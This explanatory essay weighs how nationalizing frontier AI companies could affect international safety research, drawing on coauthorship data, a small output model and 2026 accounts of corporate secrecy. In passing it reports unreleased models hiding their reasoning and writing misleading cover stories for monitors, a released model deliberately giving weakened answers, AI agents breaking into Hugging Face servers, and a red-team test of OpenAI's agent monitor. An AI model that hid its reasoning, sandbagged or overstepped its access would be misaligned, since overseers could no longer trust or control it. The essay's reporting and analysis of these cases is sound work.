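# Would nationalizing frontier AI development weaken international AI safety research?

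## What nationalization would change for safety researchers

Nationalization means that a state takes ownership of a private company or runs the company's work itself. Politicians, executives and researchers have debated for several years whether governments should nationalize the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are American or American-owned, and China also has several. No state has nationalized one, but in 2026 the US government discussed taking shares in them, set up a way to examine their models before release, and temporarily barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models.

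A government takeover would also affect safety researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as intended and on measuring and reducing their dangers. Some work at the AI companies. Others work at universities, nonprofits or public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. Many have colleagues and coauthors abroad. Whether nationalization would weaken this international work depends first on what the government does, because "nationalization" can refer to measures that affect researchers very differently.

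### Four measures under one name

The measures are public ownership, state direction, classification of results, and limits by nationality. Public ownership means the state holds some or all of a company's shares. State direction means officials decide, or help decide, what a company builds, whom it serves and when it releases a model. They can do this through contracts, licences, export rules or informal requests. Classification means a government legally restricts information to people it has cleared. It usually brings compartmentalization, which gives each person only the secret information their own task requires, so two cleared colleagues in one building may be unable to discuss their work. Limits by nationality restrict people's access according to their citizenship. One example is the US deemed export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside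 the United States as an export, so a company may need a licence to show a file to its own employee.

A government can own shares in a company without imposing secrecy or stopping its engineers from publishing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration already holds stakes in roughly 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes separating ownership from influence by placing the shares in a ring-fenced public fund with capped or suspended voting rights. Under this proposal, companies that benefit from public support would have to give something in return, which might include research access and safety testing of their models. Outside safety researchers could then end up with more access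 than they have now.

A government could control an AI company while owning almost none of it. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes a share structure in which one special share lets a trust appoint a majority of Anthropic's board and another gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes. Neither share carries any claim on the company's economic value. A government that seized only those two shares would run Anthropic while others still owned nearly all of it, and Porcaro thinks the compensation might fall well below $1.4 trillion, the valuation Anthropic was then seeking in its planned stock market listing. The legal theory is novel, and Porcaro expects lawsuits and a sceptical court.

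A government can direct AI development without owning the companies that do it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a single government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The study points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. If the government used those powers to monopolize computing resources, it could in effect forbid frontier training outside its own project without buying anyone out. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a milder approach in China, which it calls "state steering". Beijing shapes what private companies do through model registration rules, public procurement, allocation of computing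 power and party channels, so it has little need to seize them. Chinese developers still publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and study, so extensive state direction is evidently compatible with a lot of openness.

Secrecy and nationality limits have reached private American companies too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. The arrangement includes classified benchmarking, according to The Cairo Review. Later that month, the Commerce Department's order on the two Anthropic models applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's non-citizen staff, Fortune (2026) reported.

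The Cairo Review predicts that American control will grow in stages. Reporting duties and model evaluations come first, followed by government permission for risky deployments and for the release of model weights. After that come classified development streams, secure facilities and dependence on defence contracts, with outright seizure as a last resort after a crisis or after everything else has failed. If that forecast is right, most of the damage to international collaboration would come with the classified development streams, before any formal takeover.

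### The debate in late 2026

Much of the public argument about nationalization concerns who profits from AI and who commands it, but an earlier strand was about secrecy and war. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, with the decisive work done in a secure facility for classified information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a national project as one of four scenarios. It rates the risk of misuse as low, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but it rates as high the risks of war, authoritarian lock-in and losing control of the AI. It also rates the risk of losing control as high under the present arrangement of lightly regulated companies. By this assessment, a national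 project would reduce misuse but increase the danger of war and lock-in, and the risk of losing control, which most safety research addresses, would stay about the same.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, which would give a public fund votes and seats on their boards. Three days later, President Trump said that the government might take direct stakes. Lichtenberg reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been pitching a government stake to officials in private well before that. By early July, the proposed stake was 5% of each leading company, according to Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, which cites the Financial Times. The difference between the two proposals matters to safety researchers because half of the votes would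 let public representatives change a company's policy on publication or outside access, for better or worse, while a passive 5% stake would leave that policy to management.

Adam Thierer argues against nationalization in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. Under either, he argues, officials would decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed, and competition would no longer sort good ideas from bad. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. The Cairo Review uses "soft nationalization" to mean growing state authority over companies that remain private. People who disagree about whether soft nationalization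 is under way may therefore be using the term for different measures.

The proposal with the most to offer researchers appeared in August. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders called for a public takeover if investors lose faith in the two companies. The plan would turn the companies' development work into something like national laboratories overseen by Congress, with models that "could become open, transparent" and scientific cooperation in place of corporate rivalry. It would also bring salaries into line with the civil service and let employees who object go elsewhere. If Congress built such laboratories, foreign safety researchers might well gain from them. However, the essay does not address secret work or foreign staff, and the precedent is mixed, since some American national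 laboratories design nuclear weapons.

In November, Ackerman (2026) demanded in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the state use the Defense Production Act to take the companies and pay the owners nothing. That conflicts with the Fifth Amendment, which, as Porcaro explains, lets the government seize almost any kind of property but requires it to pay just compensation. Ackerman calls the matter a question of sovereignty. Seizure would not determine whether the companies then published their research or kept it secret.

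### How the damage would reach researchers

These measures would affect a safety researcher in Toronto or Berlin through access to models, publication, the movement of people, and joint testing.

Some safety experiments require only sending a model questions and reading its answers. Others require the trained parameters, so that researchers can see which internal computations produce a deceptive or dangerous answer, or retrain the model and observe what changes. Classification could end both kinds of access for anyone without clearance, while a nationality limit could end them only for foreigners. Open-weight models offer a partial substitute. Schneier and Sanders put open-source and Chinese competitors only a few months behind the leading American companies, and according to the Cairo Review, unpredictable interventions by Washington would make the Chinese models more attractive abroad.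 But researchers can't use weaker models to study dangers that first appear in the strongest systems, and those dangers worry them most.

Publication lets research groups that never meet share methods and warnings. If a company publishes a method for detecting when a model is concealing its intentions, a university group can try to break it, and the company learns from the attempt. Classification stops outsiders from learning about the method. Insiders can still read the open literature, but they lose outside criticism, because critics need to know how the method works. Compartmentalization also restricts sharing within the project, so a tester who finds odd behaviour may not be allowed to see the training records that would explain it.

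Visiting students and newly hired engineers bring practical knowledge that papers leave out, such as how to run an experiment. Deemed-export rules and security clearances make such moves slow or impossible for many foreign nationals. Even without these restrictions, government ownership could affect who works on the project, through civil-service pay or resignations. Porcaro lists the flight of engineers among the complications of a seizure. Those engineers might join universities or institutes abroad, and the international field would then gain some of what the project lost.

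Joint testing means that bodies from different countries, or a company and a foreign institute, examine the same model and compare results, ideally before its release. It depends on the other three channels, because testers need access, permission to share findings, and staff whom both governments will admit. It is also the easiest to stop, since one government's refusal is enough. The Cairo Review argues that keeping model evaluation classified within the US government is unwise as AI systems get closer to improving themselves, because any agreement on limits would have to include China.

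### Absolute harm and relative slowdown

Nationalization would cause absolute harm if these channels narrowed and safety researchers produced less than they otherwise would. This seems likely under any serious regime of secrecy. It would not necessarily make the world less safe, because the same regime may also slow capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems able to do more. Relative slowdown is the narrower claim that safety research would lose a larger share of its output than capabilities research.

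Secrecy's effect on safety research has to be compared with its effect on capabilities research, because a method for controlling a very capable system is useful if it exists before the system does. If secrecy slowed both fields by a third, each new level of capability would arrive later, and safety researchers would have done about as much work by then as they would have without secrecy. If it slowed safety research by a third and capabilities research by a tenth, they would have done less. A government could even slow safety research and still leave it further along when each new level of capability arrived, provided that it slowed capabilities research more.

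Absolute harm still matters for two reasons. First, models already in use can do damage now, so delays in understanding them are harmful whatever happens at the frontier. Second, one state's secrecy slows only some of the world's developers. If a US project held back American capabilities research while Chinese companies carried on, looking only at the United States would make the result seem safer than it was.

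### A small model

A short formula shows what a relative slowdown depends on. Let *w* be the share of a field's work done by people who end up inside the national project. Let *i* be the output of these insiders after the change, relative to before, and *o* the same figure for everyone left outside. A value of 1 means no change. The share of the field's output that survives is then

g = w·i + (1 − w)·o

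In an example with invented numbers, insiders lose a little output to security procedures, so *i* = 0.95. Outsiders lose access to the best models and most new results, so *o* = 0.4. The companies do most capabilities research (*w* = 0.9) but only half of safety research (*w* = 0.5). Capabilities research therefore keeps 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 89.5% of its output, and safety research keeps 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 67.5%. Safety research loses more, even though *i* and *o* are the same for both fields, because more of it happens outside the companies.

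As long as *i* and *o* are the same for both fields, the gap between them equals the difference in *w* multiplied by the difference between *i* and *o*. Here that is 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22, or 22 percentage points. With more of its work outside the project, safety research therefore falls behind whenever outsiders suffer more than insiders. That need not happen. Compartmentalization might cripple the insiders while outsiders get along on open-weight models, and then safety research would lose less than capabilities research. Other invented values show the range:

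| Invented case | *i* | *o* | Capabilities research keeps | Safety research keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders lose most of their access | 0.95 | 0.4 | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| Outsiders keep most of their access | 0.95 | 0.9 | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| Secrecy hampers insiders more | 0.6 | 0.9 | 63% | 75% |
| All insiders speed up | 1.39 | 0.4 | 129.1% | 89.5% |

Defenders of a national project can reply that it would put more money and computing power into safety. For safety research to keep pace with capabilities research at 89.5% in the original example, its insiders' output has to satisfy 0.5 × *i* + 0.2 = 0.895, which gives *i* = 1.39. Safety researchers inside the project would have to produce 39% more than before, while their colleagues in capabilities research produced 5% less. Barnett and Scher ask which research a national project should hand to AI systems once these can automate safety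 work, and automation on that scale could raise output by well over 39%. But the same systems could also do capabilities research. If every insider speeds up equally, as in the last row of the table, safety research recovers to 89.5% but falls further behind capabilities research than before. The project would therefore have to keep deliberately favouring safety, even under pressure from rivals. The alternative is to help safety researchers outside the project. With *i* at 0.95 in both fields, safety research keeps pace if its outsiders retain 84% of their output.

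Counts of staff and papers by employer would provide evidence for *w*. Paper counts alone are misleading because companies leave much of their work unpublished, probably more of it in capabilities research. *w* also depends on whom the project admits. A project that admits only citizens would exclude the companies' foreign employees, which would lower *w* in both fields. Hiring outside researchers would raise it. If the project hired enough outside safety researchers to raise their field's *w* from 0.5 to 0.7, safety research in the original example would keep 78.5%, though some of those hires would leave the international research community.

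The value of *i* is the hardest to establish, because a secret project stops publishing and a count of its papers would fall sharply even if the work were going well. Opened archives and later testimony from people who worked in secret on other technologies can help, especially where a comparable open effort worked on the same problem. The formula treats the two groups as independent, and this evidence might also show that they aren't. If insiders rely on outside critics to find their mistakes, a fall in *o* will eventually lower *i* too.

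The best evidence on *o* is a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some people and not others, so that comparing them can estimate its effect. A sudden loss of access to foreign journals, colleagues or models would qualify if similar researchers elsewhere kept their access. The comparison has to run for years, because papers already under way will keep appearing for some time after access ends.

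## Coauthorship in AI safety across national borders

Joint papers are the easiest part of international research to count. Authors list their institutions, so a database can show which countries work together and how often. These lists also give some evidence on *w*, the share of a field's work done by people who would end up inside a national project. Both measures depend a good deal on which papers count as safety research.

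### Who writes safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language AI safety articles that have at least one author at an organization in a given country. For 2019–2024, the United States comes first with 11,829 articles, 21% of the world total, and China second with 6,772, or 12%. Both countries' shares are larger among the most-cited 10% of articles.

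| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all | Growth | Share of the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |

A paper with authors in two countries counts for both, and some articles have no data on where their authors work. Still, about four in five articles have no recorded American author, so most safety research in this sense would initially be outside an American national project.

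ETO defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment with human intentions, monitoring of AI systems, bias, explainability, user training and robustness to unusual inputs. It excludes most work on privacy and work that only makes AI more accurate. Analysts labelled sample articles by hand, and ETO then trained a classifier using keyword rules that had to be right at least 74% of the time. The count would probably include research on whether a driverless car recognizes a stop sign in snow, which a government takeover of OpenAI would hardly affect.

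The totals are also rough. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an earlier release covering 2018–2023, found that American organizations had authors on 30% of about 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. Because the field is growing fast, that number should have risen when the window moved forward a year, but it fell to 11,829. The drop more likely reflects a change in the underlying data or the classifier than a sudden decline in American research. The earlier release also found Chinese authors less prominent in safety than in AI research overall, though it missed articles published only in Chinese.

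ETO's *Documentation* for the data behind its online Country Activity Tracker lists AI safety among the fields in which ETO counts joint papers by pair of countries. A paper by authors in New York, Oxford and Beijing counts once for each of the three pairs, so adding up the pairs overstates the number of international papers. ETO also drops any pair with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, which removes most links between small countries. The data can show whether, say, British and American safety researchers write more together than they used to, but they don't give the share of all safety papers that cross a border, so AI research as a whole has to serve as a guide to that share.

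### How much of it involves the companies

A 2026 classification of conference papers defined safety more narrowly, putting truthfulness, reliability and fairness in separate categories. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, by their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 of them as safety papers. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, before that year's NeurIPS). The steepest rise was from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024. The largest topic is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, with 657 papers.

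Of the 2,328 safety papers, 107 list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, 74 list OpenAI and 51 list Anthropic. These counts add up to 232, or 10%, which is an upper bound on the share with an author from any of the three, because a paper with authors from two of them is counted twice. If every OpenAI and Anthropic paper also had a DeepMind author, the total would be only 107, or 4.6%. The search for affiliations missed an estimated tenth of them, and correcting for this would raise the upper bound to about 11%.

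Industry's role appears even smaller in ETO's broader data. The ten companies with the most safety articles together have at most 1,787, about 3% of the total, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten.

If the true value of *w* for safety research were 10%, and *i* and *o* were unchanged, safety research in the previous section's invented example would keep 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 45.5% of its output instead of 67.5%. Its total output would depend mostly on people outside the project, who would have to retain 89% of their output for safety research to keep pace with capabilities research at 89.5%.

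But the 10% figure understates how much the field depends on these companies. Much safety work appears in preprints, workshop papers, company reports or blog posts rather than at conferences. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about control (safeguards designed to hold even if a model works against its operators), and only five are about model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the result). Both topics get far more attention outside the conferences. The count also excludes work the companies don't publish.

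The classification may also miss a company's involvement in a paper when its researcher was a mentor named only in an appendix. Fellowship programmes such as MATS pair junior researchers with experienced ones, some of whom work at the companies. MATS led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organization on the classification's list. DeepMind led 42 of its 107 papers, and its researchers contributed to 65 that others led.

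The largest omission is probably access to models. A university group that studies a company's model needs the product but not the company's staff, and its paper lists no company affiliation. This dependence also crosses borders. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) describes a WIRED analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Meta's Llama models were a key element in more than 100 papers from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen models were part of more than 60 with American authors. Both model families are open-weight, so researchers could keep using existing versions whatever a government did to the developer. Researchers who rely on a closed model have no such protection. In the formula, dependence on model access doesn't change *w*, but it makes *o*, the output of outsiders, more fragile.

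The 10% figure is too high in one respect, because a paper counts even if only one of its ten authors works at a company. This error seems small compared with the others.

### How international AI research is

Roughly a third to a half of AI papers have authors in more than one country. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) examined almost 500,000 journal and conference papers and found that nearly 50% of those from 2020 were international. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covered only leading conferences and found international shares of 40% in computer vision and 31% in language processing for 2020–2024. If safety papers are similar, a rule against working with researchers in other countries would affect a large part of the field.

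Coauthorship between the United States and China gets most of the attention because governments are most likely to cut it off. It looks strong by raw counts. ETO found that joint AI papers rose about 3% from 2020 to 2021, while Japanese government analysts found a 5% fall in US–China papers across all fields. In *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, written for the research technology company Digital Science, Ellis (2025) reported that China was still the strongest AI collaborator of the United States, Britain and the EU in data running to 2024.

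At NeurIPS, the number of papers with both American and Chinese institutions rose between 2024 and 2025, but their share of all papers fell. WIRED counted 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 (3.0%) and 141 among 5,290 in 2025 (2.7%). The trend also depends on which country's papers the share is calculated from. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of American papers with Chinese coauthors rose up to 2021, while the share of Chinese papers with American coauthors declined slightly after 2017. Both calculations count the same joint papers, but China's total output grew faster.

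### Comparing observed links with chance

In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) try to avoid this problem by estimating how many joint papers two countries would have if researchers chose foreign partners at random. Their procedure has five steps.

1. They took 1,992,760 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 from OpenAlex, an open database of scientific publications, and assigned them to countries by the authors' institutions.
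2. For each year they built a network of countries. Two countries have a link if their researchers wrote a paper together, and the weight of the link is the number of such papers.
3. They noted two totals for every country: how many other countries it works with, and how many papers it writes with them.
4. They generated 500 random networks for each year. These preserve both totals on average and leave everything else to chance. The average weight of a link across the 500 is its expected weight.
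5. They measured how far the observed weight lies from the expected one:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much that link's weight typically varies across the random networks. A positive z means that two countries work together more than their totals predict, and Gallo and colleagues treat a link as significant when z is above 2.

The number of papers two countries share doesn't by itself show how closely they collaborate. In 2021, France shared 198 papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia. But the 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's internationally coauthored papers, while the 198 were about 5% of Italy's, so France's relationship with Tunisia was closer.

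A simplified calculation shows how a raw count can rise while the tie weakens. Suppose one ignores how many partners each country has and fixes only its total of joint papers. The expected number for countries A and B is then roughly

expected ≈ (A's total × B's total) / (sum of all countries' totals)

Suppose, with invented figures, that A's total is 3,000, B's is 2,000 and the world's is 20,000. The number of joint papers expected by chance is then 300, and if the two countries write exactly that many, z is zero. Some years later, both countries' totals are 4,000 and the world's is 24,000, which raises the expected number to 667. If the two countries now write 450 joint papers, that is 50% more than before but about a third below the expected number, so z is negative. The expected number rises quickly when both countries are growing because it depends on the product of their totals.

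Gallo and colleagues found this pattern for the United States and China. The two countries have published more joint AI papers since 2008 than any other pair, and the number kept rising, but the expected number was higher and rose faster. Citations between them followed the same pattern. Averaged over 2017–2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had no significant tie with each other. Two other ways of building the random networks produced the same result.

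Politics can't fully explain the US–China gap, which has been widening since the 2000s, long before the American restrictions of the late 2010s. The largest producers of AI papers are mostly moving apart from one another on this measure. They include the most productive EU members, which have no security disputes with one another and are moving closer to their smaller neighbours. Some of the US–China gap may therefore come from the growth of large research systems.

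In coauthorship, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel drew closer to both. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States. If an American national project shut foreigners out, AI researchers in Paris or Toronto could fall back on growing ties with China, while those in London would have less to turn to.

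The coauthorship data end in 2021, which is a serious limitation because 2,262 of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference classification appeared after that year. Gallo and colleagues' method could be applied to safety papers alone, but their findings describe the conditions in which the modern field began.

### Evidence after 2021

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to 2025 with 1.4 million AI publications from the Web of Science, a commercial index. They divide the period since 2000 into four phases. Collaboration peaks in the third, from 2017 to 2021, "amid geopolitical strain", and they describe the fourth, from 2022, as one of "strategic bifurcation". The peak is consistent with a gap that had been widening since the 2000s if it is a peak in volume, because the number of joint papers can reach a record and still be lower than chance predicts.

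The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, looked beyond AI to 74 technologies and more than 7 million papers. According to ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, US–China collaboration peaked in 2019 and has fallen since. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in just over a quarter by the time of the analysis. ASPI also calculates an intensity of collaboration, which adjusts for the growth of research:

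intensity = joint output / √(A's total output × B's total output)

By this measure, US–China collaboration has fallen most of the way back to its 2005 level. The totals under the square root include papers without foreign coauthors, which Gallo and colleagues leave out. If China's output quadruples while America's stays the same, the denominator doubles, and joint output must double to keep intensity constant. Part of the fall in intensity therefore comes from China's growth, regardless of government policy. The fall in joint output since 2019 is harder to explain that way. ASPI attributes it largely to security policies, an explanation that can only be tested with the causal studies in later sections. Collaboration in AI may also have held up longer than in the other technologies, since ETO reports a small rise for 2021.

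The most alarming figure is weak evidence that international coauthorship has collapsed. Li and colleagues calculated the share of coauthor pairs at top conferences who work in different countries. In machine learning it fell to 5% in 2020–2024, far below the other branches of AI, and they suspect that worsening relations between the United States and China are to blame. However, the share of machine-learning papers with industry partners also dropped sharply in the same years, to 11%, and tension with China wouldn't obviously stop researchers at American universities from writing papers with Google. Li and colleagues offer separate explanations for the two declines, and they may be right, but gaps in the records of where authors work would lower both figures.

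### What coauthorship misses

Much international safety work produces no joint research paper. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists contributors from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Lab, Britain's AISI, the EU AI Office, and the Japanese and Korean safety institutes. ETO's count omits it because ETO's definition excludes research agendas. The count also leaves out shared tests, private warnings and criticism of drafts.

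Some papers that look international involve little exchange between countries. A paper can count as international because its coauthors work in one company's London and California offices, or because a single author holds posts at universities in two countries. If a government took over the company, collaboration between its offices might continue unchanged or stop abruptly, depending on whether the government let the foreign office join the project.

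Affiliations also don't show where researchers come from. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Of these, 57% earned their first degree in China, but only 41% worked there, and 34% worked in the United States. About 31% of the Chinese-educated authors worked outside China, or about 18% of the whole sample. A first degree is an imperfect sign of citizenship, but many of these researchers are presumably foreign nationals in the countries where they work. When a Chinese and an American researcher at Stanford write a paper together, databases record it as American only, even though deemed-export rules could affect their collaboration.

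## What private AI companies already keep from outside researchers

Private companies already keep much of their work secret. The more they withhold, the less outside researchers could lose in a government takeover. In the formula, *o* is the ratio of outsiders' output after nationalization to their output before it, and it could exceed 1 if the government forced the companies to open up.

### What stays inside the companies

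Google DeepMind appears on more conference papers about safety than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it has made publishing harder. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that DeepMind had tightened its vetting and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo should mostly hold back capabilities research, since competitors would copy it. A company loses less by publishing a safety method, and may even want its rivals to adopt it. But it also has a reason to suppress findings that make its products look bad, and some of those will be about safety.

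Companies also keep their strongest models to themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Outside researchers want to study that behaviour but can't access the models that show it.

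Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. That would cut most outsiders off from the frontier even without a government order. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January and is moving more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. So a private company can shift effort towards safety without being ordered to, but outsiders benefit from this shift only if Anthropic publishes the results.

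A company may withhold some of a model's abilities even after releasing it. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers about how to build powerful AI models when it was released in June 2026. Safety researchers need some of the same knowledge, because training a model to misbehave in order to study it takes much the same skills as training it to do better. Weakened answers are also harder to notice than refusals, so an outsider who used Fable 5 to measure how well AI can do AI research might have underestimated that ability.

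### METR's missing evidence

The clearest case of withholding comes from an unusually open collaboration between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They conducted about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

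METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Other researchers therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

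In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible but more reassuring than the private one.

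Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway and METR never obtained the figure. This may be the worst loss for the question of relative slowdown, because the figure would have given outsiders a baseline for judging whether nationalization had shifted the balance.

The redactions were also heavier than in METR's earlier reviews. In March, METR (2026) received a version of an Anthropic report with five passages that the public version left out. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto or redact a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but removed nothing. That review relied only on the company's internal report, while the November assessment went much deeper. A company may show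 evaluators more because it can stop them from publishing it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he accepts them if the assessment could not have happened without them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers raised the question of what employees may tell an outside evaluator. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026 and later named the three as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The company did not say what the information was or who received it.

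The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. Both accounts appear in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

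Outsiders can't settle this dispute because the evidence is confidential. OpenAI has a real interest in enforcing its rules, since a company that can't trust people with secrets will share them with fewer people, including evaluators. But if Korbak is right, employees whose job is to talk to an evaluator can't know which conversation will get them fired, so the prudent response is to say less. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes the three as writing that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". This is testimony from one side, and no one has published a measure of the effect.

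### What the companies share

Outside researchers do get a lot of information from the companies. The companies publish safety papers, and with most major models they release a system card, a long document describing the model's abilities, tests and risks. Some of their staff mentor at MATS, and they also submit to outside reviews. METR's *Updates* lists eight reviews, tests and evaluations in 2026 that concern Anthropic or OpenAI, six of them about Anthropic. In one, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results on 22 October, after the dismissals, but the testers had examined the system as it stood in July, so the study doesn't show whether staff have become more guarded since.

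These reviews can be critical. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the weight the company placed on a small survey of its staff. Still, the company controls the terms. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had ten business days of access to the model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR has acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions.

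Most of this access goes to a few organizations, several of them in California. Foreign researchers mostly receive the published results. Even a government body can lose access. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AISI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

### What a state could stop or compel

A government that ran the companies could stop nearly all of this. It could withhold papers, end outside reviews, close fellowships to foreigners and cut off customers abroad. Some of these powers don't require ownership, as the June order on Anthropic's models showed.

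A government could also compel more disclosure than the companies offer. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the US government required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full METR assessment. A legislature abroad has less leverage. A committee of Britain's House of Commons requested the unredacted assessment, and Anthropic refused on 4 December, though it accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), which requested a confidential copy by 11 December but named no penalty for a second refusal.

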